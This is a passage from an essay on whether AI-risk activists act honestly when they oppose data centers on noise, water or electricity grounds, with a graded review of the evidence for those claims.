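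A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one, especially when the law bars the real one. A council that refuses a data center because of AI but cites traffic in its findings is using a pretext, even if the traffic would be terrible. Pretexts are more serious when officials use them, because officials have power over the applicant and must give reasons the applicant can challenge.

### Three questions and the mitigation test

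One can start judging a case of proxy advocacy by asking whether the speaker believes the claim. If she doesn't, she is lying or close to it, whatever her motives.

If she does believe the claim, the next question is whether she invites listeners to take it as her own reason for opposing the project. She can do this without saying "my reason is", for example by speaking as an aggrieved neighbor.

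Finally, would knowing her real reason give the listeners good grounds to change how much weight they give the claim? Bad grounds don't count, though people may well act on them, for example by discounting a speaker because they believe everyone who worries about AI is a crank.

Immanuel Kant proposed a related test, under which a policy is wrong if making it public would defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity applies the test to imaginary courts that aim at peace but let people think they aim at justice, so that people accept rulings more readily. Announcing this policy would defeat it, but announcing a more general policy, of letting people think that one legitimate goal is another whenever that works best, would not. Proxy advocacy raises the same difficulty, because the result depends on how generally the policy is stated. "I will talk about noise so that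 nobody discounts me for fearing AI" fails if the speaker announces it, while "speakers should use arguments that the board can act on" does not. To improve the test, the philosopher David Luban suggested that when a policy fails because people would distrust it, the failure is a sign of injustice only if their distrust has morally good grounds.

Listeners have good reason for distrust when they are relying on the speaker herself. If thirty people complain about noise, a board may reasonably conclude that the noise will be serious. It would have less reason to think so if it knew that twenty of them would oppose any data center anywhere. A developer considering quieter equipment also needs to know whether it would satisfy any of them. The accuracy of a decibel reading does not depend on who submits it, though a board might check it more carefully if the person who took it had a motive to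 choose an unusually noisy night.

The mitigation test (would she drop the objection if the developer fixed the nuisance?) is easy to misread. Many sincere residents would still oppose a silent data center because of its traffic or appearance, so failing the test shows only that she has reasons besides the one she stated. It also helps to ask whether she would have made the objection if she had no fear of AI. If so, she has two real reasons and may fairly mention either one.

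An activist who talks about noise only because she fears AI has a gap between her argument and her motive. *Motive Matters*, a paper on insincerity in politics, imagines a person who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and who would otherwise oppose it less strongly or not at all. He can offer respectable arguments, but the paper distinguishes people who disagree "for good reasons" from people who merely disagree with good reasons. The activist's fear of a global catastrophe is a far better motive than racial dislike, but, like his, it is not the reason she gives.

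### Six speakers at one hearing

Suppose a county board is considering a special permit for a data center on a rural road. The permit criteria cover noise, water and traffic, and six speakers oppose the project.

Joan lives across the road from the project and minds the noise. Her neighbor Walt minds the noise too and also fears AI, but he talks only about the noise. Kit is an AI-risk activist from a city an hour away. She has read the acoustics study and believes it, but she doesn't care about the noise. Neil, another activist, repeats a figure for the project's water use that he knows is false. A speaker for Fox Hollow Neighbors presents a consultant's noise report. A foundation that works on AI risk set up the group, named it and funds it. Ruth tells the board that she came because she fears advanced AI. She says she knows the board can't decide on that basis, but she would like it to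 read the acoustics study anyway.

| Speaker | Believes the claim? | Presents it as their own reason? | Should the real reason change its weight? | Would stop opposing the project if the nuisance were fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Yes | Yes, truthfully | She has no other reason | Yes |
| Walt | Yes | Yes, and it is one of two | Slightly | No |
| Kit | Yes | Depends on her words | Not for the study, but yes for personal appeals | No |
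| Neil | No | Yes | The claim deserves no weight anyway | No |
| Fox Hollow Neighbors | Yes | Yes, through its name | Yes | Its funder would not |
| Ruth | Yes | No | The board already knows it | No |

Walt has done nothing wrong. He would have come even if he had never heard of AI risk, and he doesn't have to list all his reasons, just as Joan doesn't have to mention that she dislikes the developer. His silence would become a problem if the developer offered to enclose the fans and asked whether he would then drop his opposition.

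Kit's case is harder and can depend on her exact words. If she says that the study predicts 58 decibels at the nearest bedrooms and that the county allows 50, she gives the board something to check and implies little about herself. If she says "We deserve to sleep at night", she leads the board to think that she lives nearby and is worried about her own sleep. If a board member then asks whether enclosing the fans would satisfy her, "Yes" would be a lie, and "It would certainly help" would be true but misleading, much like Mary's answer about Valentino.

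Neil is lying by every definition above. Even if the stakes justified the lie, as some people would argue, it would still be a lie. He also puts the honest opponents at risk, because a court may overturn the board's decision if the board relies on his figure.

The Fox Hollow report may contain no false sentences, but people can deceive without saying anything, for instance by wearing a police uniform when they are not police officers. The group's name similarly leads the board to think that neighbors organized and paid for the opposition, which the board may take as a sign of how much the project would hurt them. If two hundred residents have since joined, the name is partly accurate, and their reasons are as good as Joan's regardless of who paid for the leaflets. The group should still say who funds it and why.

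Ruth misleads nobody, and her copy of the study is worth as much as Kit's. Her disclosure took about ten seconds, so it is hard to argue that the board's rules forced Kit to keep quiet.

### The argument that proxy advocacy is innocent

A defender of Kit could reason as follows.

1. The board's job is to decide whether the evidence meets the permit criteria.
2. A speaker's motive doesn't affect whether her evidence is true or whether it meets those criteria.
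3. The law prevents the board from acting on AI risk, so a speaker who leaves it out is respecting the limits of the proceeding.
4. Everyone knows that advocates choose arguments to suit the forum, so nobody treats an argument as a confession of motive.
5. A speaker who says only what she believes, and gives nobody a false belief, deceives nobody.
6. Proxy advocacy is therefore innocent when the speaker believes her claims.

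Rejecting an acoustics study because of who submitted it would be an error in reasoning. But speakers at hearings also describe how they live, what they fear and what would satisfy them, and the board has only their word for these things.

The law's exclusion of AI risk explains why Kit shouldn't spend her three minutes on loss of control, but it doesn't justify leaving out her reason for coming, which she could state in one sentence. The Tucson resident who told the city that some of their concerns were outside the scope of zoning named those concerns anyway.

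Defenders often compare proxy advocates to lawyers, who argue in the alternative. A lawyer may say that her client never signed the contract and that, if he did, it is void. Nobody assumes she is stating her own beliefs. But a lawyer's role is public. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer who appears for a client at a legislative or agency hearing to disclose that she is representing someone. The comparison therefore works for a lawyer who says she represents an AI-safety group, and for Ruth. It works much less well for Kit, whom the board may take for an ordinary member of the public speaking for herself.

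### The argument that it wrongs listeners

The opposing argument starts from what people normally infer at a hearing.

1. A person who complains about a nuisance normally leads listeners to think that she minds it.
2. The proxy advocate knows this and relies on it.
3. The listeners' belief is false, because she would fight the project just as hard without the nuisance.
4. Listeners act on that belief when they judge how serious the nuisance is, offer concessions or decide whom to work with.
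5. It is wrong to get people to act on a false belief that one has deliberately encouraged, if the truth would give them good reason to act differently.
6. Proxy advocacy therefore wrongs its listeners, even when every claim is true.

The weakest step is the claim that the advocate relies on the false belief. Kit may foresee that some people will take her for a worried neighbor without wanting them to. Most philosophers who define deception require an intention, so they would not count this as deception. One test is to imagine someone revealing her motive halfway through the hearing. She was relying on the study if her case would be just as strong, and on the mistake if she would be dismayed because her testimony had lost its force.

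How much listeners act on a speaker's supposed motive depends on the kind of decision they are making. Leaving out the real reason is easiest to excuse at a permit hearing, where the board should not decide by how many people are on each side, and hardest to excuse before a council considering a rezoning, where it matters more who the speakers are and speakers are freer to talk about AI.

Other opponents may have a stronger complaint than the board does. Joan might share her savings, contacts and time with Kit because she assumes they both want a quieter road. If the developer offers a good noise settlement and Kit advises her to reject it, Joan needs to know that Kit would give the same advice about any offer.

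The two arguments are mostly about different kinds of speech. The defender is right about evidence that listeners can check for themselves, but the critic's objection holds for anything they accept because of who the speaker seems to be. An advocate has a good defense if she sticks to the evidence, answers questions truthfully and does not pose as a neighbor, though that defense weakens the more she refers to the community as "us".

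### What political philosophers ask of public arguments

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens who disagree about religion and morality should justify laws to each other with reasons that others could reasonably accept. He meant this idea, which he called public reason, mainly for judges, officials and candidates dealing with fundamental questions, so it applies to a county noise hearing only by analogy. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) held that people exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer for it are sufficient. A person can believe that a reason is sufficient without being moved by it. Kit can test whether she believes this about the noise by imagining a cold-storage warehouse with equally loud fans on the same site. If she would be content to see it approved, she does not think the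 noise is enough to refuse a permit.

Some philosophers would ask more of Kit. Robert Audi proposed that religious citizens who want to restrict what others may do should have an adequate secular reason and be willing to offer it. He also proposed a stricter principle, that the secular reason should actually motivate them. Kit could satisfy the equivalent of the weaker principle but not the stricter one. The usual objection to the stricter principle is that a well-justified law does not become bad because some supporters had other motives. The principle would also be almost impossible to enforce.

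Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) distinguishes sincerity from candor. Roughly, a judge is sincere if she believes the justification she gives, and candid if she also discloses how she really reached the decision. His later *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) defends sincerity in public argument more generally. By the 2008 distinction, Kit may be sincere without being candid. That seems tolerable in a witness, whose evidence the board can test, but much less so in a board member, because people subject to a decision are entitled to know its basis.

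Rawls also described an honest way to argue from reasons one doesn't share, which he called reasoning from conjecture. For example, a secular citizen might try to show a religious neighbor that the neighbor's own faith supports religious freedom. Rawls insisted that the secular citizen openly say she does not hold the beliefs she is arguing from and explain why she is arguing this way. Schwartzman's *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) develops the method and defends it against the charge of insincerity.

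Ruth does something very similar when she offers the board a reason it can use and says it is not the reason she came. Kit has one advantage over the secular citizen, since she believes everything she says about noise. But she leaves out the explanation Rawls required.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, was more tolerant of insincerity. In a public debate, people can't argue for a policy just because it is good for them, so they must at least pretend to care about the common good. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster examines the further claim that people who keep up the pretense eventually come to care. He later wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* explains how Elster applied the idea to the assemblies that wrote the American constitution of 1787 and the French one of 1791, where even self-interested delegates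 had reason to look for impartial arguments.

This defense does not fit proxy advocacy about AI very well. Elster's hypocrites replace a selfish reason with a public one, but an activist who fears human extinction already has a public reason and replaces it with a narrower one about fan noise. Arguing about noise might still do her some good, because she has to learn how acousticians measure it and, after a few months of meetings, may come to care whether Joan sleeps.

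It might also make her worse at judging evidence. One of Elster's objections was that people tend to adopt whichever theory of the common good favors them, often without conscious dishonesty. An activist whose argument depends on a data center seriously draining the local aquifer will readily believe an alarming figure and be reluctant to check it. Damele notes that Elster also thought people who choose their principles "à la carte" often seem insincere, as will someone who has only ever mentioned groundwater in connection with data centers.

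Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, distinguishes expressive sincerity (roughly, saying what one thinks) from discursive integrity (roughly, taking responsibility for what one has said). Kit could show discursive integrity by withdrawing the noise objection once the developer had solved the problem, and saying that she still opposed the project for another reason. Moving straight on to traffic, and then to the color of the roof, would suggest that she never intended to accept an answer to the noise objection.

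### Two real pieces of advice

In 2026, as voting opened in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, someone worried about AI catastrophe proposed on an internet forum that people who feared AI should join the popular movement against data centers, instead of defending data centers while asking for technical regulation. Many of the forum's members were campaigning for Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, but the writer thought that even a Bores victory would achieve little in a deadlocked Congress.

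The writer did not think a data-center moratorium was good policy, but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for some influence over its terms. The writer imagined asking a relative on a county commission to add a clause to a data-center ban, barring AI companies from offering untested models in the county. In this scenario, the relative objected that this was a matter for the state. The writer did not mind, because a legal fight would at least make people think about what an untested model is. The writer also proposed adding clauses about frontier models to statewide ballot measures, even if most voters never noticed them.

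Asking the relative for the clause is not proxy advocacy, because the clause puts the real concern in the text of the law. Supporting a measure one dislikes in return for something one wants is not deceptive either, if the other side knows about the trade. But the writer has admitted to not believing in the moratorium as policy, so campaigning for the moratorium itself would fall short of Rawls's standard. Telling voters that the moratorium was needed to save water would be worse, unless the writer believed it.

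The ballot clause is more troubling. It would be public, but a plan that works just as well if voters overlook the clause shows little respect for their judgment, and campaigners who advertised only the protection of local water would be encouraging them to overlook it. California's constitution limits each ballot initiative to a single subject, partly to prevent this kind of combination. The state's courts apply the rule leniently, but a clause on testing AI models in a land-use measure would still invite a legal challenge.

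The second piece of advice comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies. Its *Zoning & Land Use* recommends that local governments prohibit data centers in commercial and mixed-use zones. It says the prohibition "should be framed as a community health measure", so that communities invest first in housing, grocery stores and businesses that bring long-term jobs. The institute says openly that its wider purpose is to help local governments "stop, slow, and restrict" data-center development.

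The sentence gives a reason that a council could sincerely hold, even though the word "framed" sounds like an instruction to invent one. Every ordinance needs a statement of purpose, and somebody has to choose what goes into it. The advice is also on a public website, where a developer's lawyers can read it. It would lead to a pretext only if a council cited community health while its real aim was to obstruct AI, and would not have acted for health alone. A useful check is how the council treats other buildings that bring few shops or jobs. If it bans data centers from a commercial district but welcomes large self-storage warehouses, its stated purpose is hard to believe.

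The guide also discusses whether an ordinance should name data centers. A town could instead regulate "large-load customers" or "high-impact facilities", which may help if state law restricts rules on data centers or if developers complain of discrimination. The neutral wording would disguise the town's aim if the town intended to apply the rule only to data centers, but not if the rule really covered every large user of electricity. The AI Now Institute warns that manufacturers might join the opposition to a rule that broad.

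The AI Now Institute's stated concerns include pollution, labor standards and surveillance, so none of this makes it an AI-risk group using local arguments as cover. It also recommends that governments pass rules against harmful uses of AI alongside their rules on data centers, so it argues openly about the technology itself, though mostly about harms that are not catastrophic.

### Coalitions whose members have different reasons

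Very few political coalitions would exist if all their members had to share the same reasons. Philosophers of public reason disagree about how much sharing is necessary. Tyndal (2019) contrasts two models in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*. The consensus model requires people to justify laws with public reasons based on shared standards, while the convergence model does not. Under the convergence model, a law can be justified to Joan because of the noise and to Ruth because of AI risk, if each has a good enough reason of her own.

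Legislators often reach agreements like this. When Italy wrote its constitution after the Second World War, the Christian Democrats wanted it to declare marriage indissoluble and the left did not. According to Damele, the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro and the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti compromised on calling the family a "natural society", a phrase each party could interpret in its own way. Both men knew they disagreed about what it meant, so neither was deceiving the other.

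Coalitions become suspect when one partner stays hidden. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted less drinking, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal bars and shops to close. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, because the Baptists make a public moral case and the much less visible bootleggers help pay for the politics.

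Yandle advised looking at the details of a rule to see who gains. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but never a ban on drinking it. One of his modern examples is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States, whose product would otherwise have been at a disadvantage. Another is the protection of the northern spotted owl, which closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own land, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but the shortage raised lumber prices, and its profits in one quarter rose 81% from a year earlier. A reassessment, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), found that the moral arguments that succeed vary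 greatly from one presidential administration to the next, which suggests that the public argument can change while the hidden partner's interests stay the same.

In the data-center fight, AI-risk activists are more like the Baptists than the bootleggers. They are less visible than the residents and want something different, but their motive is moral and they don't expect to make money if a project is refused. The companies that already own data centers are closer to bootleggers. A ban on new construction that exempts existing buildings could make those buildings more valuable, much as strict rules for new power plants protected the old ones.

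Yandle's method can still be applied to the activists. A coalition concerned only with local nuisance would ask for setbacks, noise limits and water monitoring. If its draft ordinance also limits the number of AI chips in a building, some member has another aim. There is nothing wrong with that if the other members know who wants the limit and why.

The coalition's members most need to know when each of them would settle. Some of Joan's neighbors would gladly take a settlement like Saline Township's. Kit never would, and if her organization were paying for the lawyers, she might be able to keep the case going long after the people who live on the road wanted it to end. A coalition can avoid this by writing down at the start which terms it would accept and who decides. Kit could not honestly agree to such a document without telling the others what she wants.

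## How accurate the noise, water and electricity-price arguments are

An AI-risk activist who objects to a data center's noise or water use has a much weaker defense if her claims are wrong. Whether they are accurate usually depends on the site. Data centers use a small share of the nation's water, but Google's data centers in one Oregon town use about a third of the town's supply. So neither national averages nor another town's problems are strong evidence about a particular project.

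### Noise

Most data center noise comes from the fans and chillers that cool the building day and night. Regular tests of backup diesel generators add to it, as do gas turbines at some sites. Outdoors, sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Equipment that produces 58 decibels at a house 500 feet away would produce about 46 at 2,000 feet, before allowing for walls, hills or wind. In 2009 the World Health Organization's European office recommended keeping average outdoor noise at night below 40 decibels, although many ordinary streets are louder.

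Most noise ordinances use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, because human ears are less sensitive to them. Low frequencies also pass through walls more easily. A data center can therefore comply with a local limit while people nearby still hear a hum in their bedrooms.

Nobody seems to have measured data-center noise systematically across the country. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission reported in December 2024 that nearly a third of them were near homes and that constant noise from some sites disturbed neighbors. Lawsuits add complaints but few measurements. *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a litigation survey by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a proposed class action in Mississippi on behalf of more than 10,000 people. The plaintiffs allege "loud, persistent, and low-frequency noise and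 vibrations" from gas turbines that power a data center. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

Developers can often reduce the noise. After residents of Chandler, Arizona, complained for years about a hum, the data-center company CyrusOne fitted its chillers with sound-absorbing covers, and the city later required sound studies for new projects. The mitigation test is therefore easiest to apply to noise complaints.

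### How much water a data center uses

Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source. Consumption is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. Data centers evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other customers of public water systems, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Data centers use air or a liquid to carry heat away from the servers. A liquid can circulate in a closed loop without being used up, but the building still has to release the heat outdoors. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water to do this but saves electricity. Dry cooling blows air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and uses almost no water. Companies report that water-cooled sites can need 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, so a town that insists on dry cooling saves water but increases electricity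 use.

The phrase "closed-loop" on a permit application may describe only the first stage of cooling. Han and colleagues found that the owner of a new data center with a closed-loop system had still secured 8 million gallons of water a day, because the building will release heat by evaporation in the hottest weather.

Two large data centers on either side of the Nebraska–Iowa border show how much design and workload affect water use. Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed 1.3 billion gallons in 2025, according to the Nebraska news site Flatwater Free Press. Meta's 4-million-square-foot site in nearby Sarpy County withdrew between 27 million and 38 million gallons a year from 2020 to 2024. According to Trellis, a publication on corporate sustainability, 4.3 billion gallons would irrigate 29 golf courses in the Southwest for a year. By that measure, Google's site uses about as much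 water as nine courses, and Meta's uses at most a quarter as much as one.

U.S. data centers directly consumed 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate reported by Latitude Media. The laboratory put their indirect use, mostly at power plants, at 12 times as much. The indirect estimate depends heavily on method. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, explains that the laboratory counted hydropower, whose reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation, while two other federal estimates left it out. Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the laboratory's report, now doubts that power-plant water belongs in the total, because people seldom count it for other industries.

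Data centers' water use is growing quickly. Google's water use rose 34% in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). But Han and colleagues project that all US data centers will account for only 0.6% to 1.1% of withdrawals from public water systems in 2030 if their water intensity stays at its 2024 level.

### Why a small total can still strain a town

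Water utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year, when data centers that cool by evaporation need the most water. A typical public water customer's peak use is perhaps twice its average. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the example of a Microsoft facility in Wisconsin that averages only 23,000 gallons a day, about as much as 75 households. The company asked for a peak supply of 700,000 gallons a day, as much as more than 2,000 households use on average. Because that peak is about thirty times the average, multiplying it by 365 would greatly exaggerate the facility's annual use, though quoting only the annual total would make the project look trivial.

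Many water utilities have little spare capacity. A water authority representative in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" in response to a data center's request for 6 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues estimate that the new water capacity data centers will need by 2030 is worth roughly $10 billion, or as much as $58 billion if the industry grows fast. That is small compared with the industry's spending on AI but large for a town. Even if the developer pays, the town may have to wait years for new pipes.

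The Dalles, Oregon, has had Google data centers since 2006. The data centers used 12% of the city's water in 2012 and a third in 2024, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow* (2026). University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026) says they consumed roughly 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total. The city is trying to expand its reservoir into a national forest. Its mayor says that Google "is really not a factor", although the city's own water plan provides for the company's needs.

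Residents often can't check such claims. The city of The Dalles spent months in court trying to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper before the figures came out. Seven of the twenty largest operators still publish no figure for water use per unit of computing, according to Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper funded by Amazon Web Services.

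### The error in *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a widely read 2025 book about OpenAI and the AI industry, describes how residents of Cerrillos, Chile, fought a proposed Google data center. The first edition said the data center could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population of about 88,000.

Google's application listed 169 liters of water a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. A government document gave the town's use in 2019 as 5,097,946 liters, which would make Google's figure 1,045 times the town's. But the document had labeled cubic meters as liters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so the correct ratio is 1.045.

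Andy Masley found the mistake by calculating how much water it implied each resident used. His answer, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, was about 0.2 liters a day, a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. He guessed that somebody had confused the units. Hao wrote to him in November 2025 and sent her source, and she and a Chilean colleague then confirmed the error. Hao (2025) published a correction on December 17, credited Masley and took full responsibility. In the corrected text, the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

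She corrected a second passage at the same time. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. The researchers she cited had projected that AI would withdraw that much water, most of which power plants would return to rivers and lakes. Their figure for consumption was about a tenth as large.

Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 liters a second, the most that Google would be allowed to draw. Google's data centers in The Dalles had a similar limit and used about 20% of it, so Masley estimated that the Chilean site would have added 3% to the demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. (His assumptions actually give about 2.6%.) Hao replied that researchers don't agree on how much to discount a permitted maximum, and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase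 at three data centers. Google's use in The Dalles has doubled since the year Masley relied on, which supports her point. A careful speaker would give both the maximum and the average, since the maximum determines how big the pipes must be and the average matters more to an aquifer.

The corrected comparison is still striking. Google halted the project in 2024 after a court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change would affect the aquifer, so stopping it didn't require a thousandfold error.

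### Masley's wider complaint and the reply to it

Masley thinks the error is typical of coverage in which alarming numbers spread without their corrections. His main example is a 2019 estimate that training one AI model emitted as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. Researchers later found the figure about 90 times too high, partly because it assumed Google had tested thousands of candidate models at full size, when Google had used small versions. By then the estimate had appeared in the most cited paper on the ethics of language models, and he found that the press barely covered the correction. He also argues that people judge AI's water use without comparing it to other uses of water. WIRED (2025) agrees that such comparisons are fair, noting that one burger takes more than 400 gallons to produce.

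Masley goes further and writes that data centers don't seem to have harmed access to water anywhere in America. Researchers who accept his national comparisons resist that conclusion. Koomey told WIRED that people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computers, but that data-center water is "not something where you can just hand-wave it away". Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, said there was no nationwide crisis but expected "a big problem" in places already short of water. A UC Berkeley team quoted by LAist similarly concluded that new local use compared with the available local supply matters most.

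The researchers have the better argument about individual towns, because the water used to produce a burger came from somewhere else and doesn't help a local utility that has run out of capacity. But they have mostly documented strain, delay and expense, which is far from showing that households have lost their water. A speaker who tells a board that the taps will run dry therefore needs evidence about the local water system.

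ITIF calls water "a convenient hook" for people who really object to data centers or AI in general, because it gives them access to regulatory procedures. That may well be true of some opponents, but it doesn't affect whether a given town has enough water.

### Contaminated wells in Oregon

Water pollution has received less attention than water use, but it has led to one of the largest payments. In Morrow and Umatilla counties, in northeastern Oregon, at least 634 household wells exceed the federal nitrate limit of 10 milligrams per liter. High levels can be fatal to infants, and researchers have linked long-term exposure to cancer. Most of the nitrate comes from farming and food processing. For years the Port of Morrow collected nitrogen-rich wastewater from its industrial tenants and sent it to farms, which spread more of it on their fields than the crops could absorb.

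Amazon has run data centers there since 2011. In *Pearson, et al. v. Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2026), residents allege that the company passes cooling water through its system three or four times. Some of the water evaporates on each pass, which concentrates the nitrate in the rest. They say wastewater from one facility averaged as much as 56.6 milligrams per liter, and that Amazon sends the port at least 250 million gallons of wastewater a year.

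Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million without admitting fault. Its spokesperson said the region's groundwater problems began decades before the data centers opened (Baumhardt, 2026, *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution*). The residents' own complaint supports that timeline, since 23% of groundwater samples already exceeded the federal limit in the mid-1990s. OPB's *Port of Morrow to spend $200 million for water quality improvements* (2022) reports the port's claim that it causes only about 3.5% of the basin's nitrate, though the port had an obvious interest in a low figure.

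Evaporation also concentrates nitrate without creating any. The residents argue that Amazon's wastewater fills the port's storage ponds, so the port spreads more polluted water on the fields than it otherwise would. No court has tested that argument. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on June 12, 2026, and the money will go mainly toward wells and public water projects. Two agricultural companies have since settled for another $31.2 million, according to Hagens Berman, the residents' law firm, and a trial of the remaining defendants is due in September 2027. The residents were right that their water was unsafe, and data centers were plausibly part of the cause, but citing the case as proof that data centers poison wells leaves out the farms' contribution.

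### Electricity bills

A household's bill covers the cost of generating electricity, carrying it over long-distance lines and delivering it through local wires. State regulators decide which costs a utility may pass on to customers and how to divide them among homes, shops and industry. Data centers can raise household bills by competing for scarce power, which drives up the wholesale price. Utilities may also build plants and lines for data centers and charge part of the cost to all their customers. This hurts households most if a data center closes early or never opens.

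More demand can also lower bills, because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so those costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year and the utility needs no new equipment, the figure falls to 8.3 cents. If serving the data center adds $300 million a year in costs, the figure rises to 10.8 cents, and households pay more unless regulators make the data center pay the difference.

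The strongest evidence of harm comes from PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. Its independent market monitor recalculated three auctions held in 2024 and 2025 without existing or planned data centers, and attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total cost to those data centers. Utilities pass these costs on to customers, and PJM expected the second auction to raise some bills by 1% to 5%.

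Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that in the US states where electricity demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2024, prices generally fell after adjusting for inflation. They attributed much of the increase in other states to other causes, including aging local wires and wildfires. But most of the AI boom came after that period. Virginia's audit commission found that data centers were paying their share of costs in 2024, but that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation.

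Regulators can shift the risk back to the companies. In 2025 Ohio approved rules requiring large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less. A town has much less control over bills than a state regulator does. PJM's prices depend on demand across the region, so residents who defeat a data center will save very little if the developer builds it elsewhere on the same grid.

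### Local air pollution

Most of the pollution from running data centers comes from power plants, which may be hundreds of miles away. An earlier paper that shares several authors with *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimated that illness and death from this pollution could cost more than $20 billion a year by 2030. That is a modeled projection for the whole country, and it is of little use for judging the air on a particular street.

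Diesel backup generators are the usual source of air pollution near data centers. They are dirty, but operators run them mostly for tests and power failures. Virginia's audit commission found that they contributed little to regional air pollution, even in the part of the state with the most data centers.

Gas turbines that run continuously are a more serious concern. They emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The NAACP, a civil-rights group, is suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over what it says are more than 33 turbines operating without the required federal air permits. xAI says the turbines are temporary and sit on trailers, so the permit rules for fixed sources don't apply. According to Arnold & Porter, the US Justice Department has asked the court to dismiss the case on national-security grounds without addressing whether the turbines are legal. A ruling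 on the permits would not by itself show how much pollution the neighbors breathe.

### Faribault's environmental review

Opponents can also have a sound complaint when nobody knows how bad the effects will be. Archer Datacenters wants to build up to 500,000 square feet of data centers on 84 acres in Faribault, Minnesota. In August 2025 the city council accepted a short environmental assessment and decided that the project didn't need a full environmental impact statement. A nonprofit, the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, appealed.

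On June 8, 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled against the city, finding too little evidence for the city's conclusions on noise and air quality, according to Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2026). The project's estimated greenhouse-gas emissions fell by 98% between the draft and final assessments, and the city never explained why. Nothing in the record showed that the city had considered the combined effect of this and other projects, so the judges were "left to guess" how it had ruled out such an effect.

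The court also rejected the city and the developer's argument that later permits would deal with anything still unknown, according to Climate Litigation Database's *In re Approving the Findings of Fact and Record of Decision*. Faribault had to order a full study or postpone its decision while it gathered the missing information.

The court didn't find that the data center would be loud or dirty, and its opinion doesn't bind other courts. Archer told MPR News (*Appeals court rules against Faribault*, 2026) that the design had been preliminary and that it still expected to avoid a full study. But the ruling supports the argument that the city should find out what a project will do before approving it. Almost any opponent can make that argument honestly, including one who fears AI.

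### Grading the arguments

| Argument | Grade | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise disturbs people who live close by | True in some places | Distance, equipment and sound barriers |
| Summer demand can strain a local water system | Well supported | Evaporative cooling and a utility with little spare capacity |
| AI is draining the nation's drinking water | Usually overstated | Direct use is a small share of public supply |
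| Data centers contaminate wells | True in some places, at most | Where the wastewater goes; no court has ruled on Amazon's share in Oregon |
| Data centers have raised electricity costs in the PJM region | Well supported | How each state passes auction costs on to households |
| A new data center always raises local bills | Usually overstated | Spare grid capacity and who pays for new equipment |
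| On-site gas turbines worsen the air nearby | True in some places | Hours of use, pollution controls and distance |
| Backup diesel generators seriously pollute a whole region | Usually overstated | How often operators run them |

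## What courts do when a public body hides its real reason

If a town cites noise when it refuses a data center but its officials are really afraid of AI, the developer can sue and argue that the noise was a pretext. Courts have heard few such claims about AI, but they have decided similar cases about nuclear power. Federal law reserved radiation safety for federal regulators and left states in charge of land use and the economics of electricity. A state that feared radiation therefore had a strong incentive to give economic reasons for restricting nuclear plants.

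### California's economic reason

In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of spent fuel. Utilities argued that the ban's real purpose was safety. In *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that federal law would override a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns", so it had to decide whether California had some other reason for the ban.

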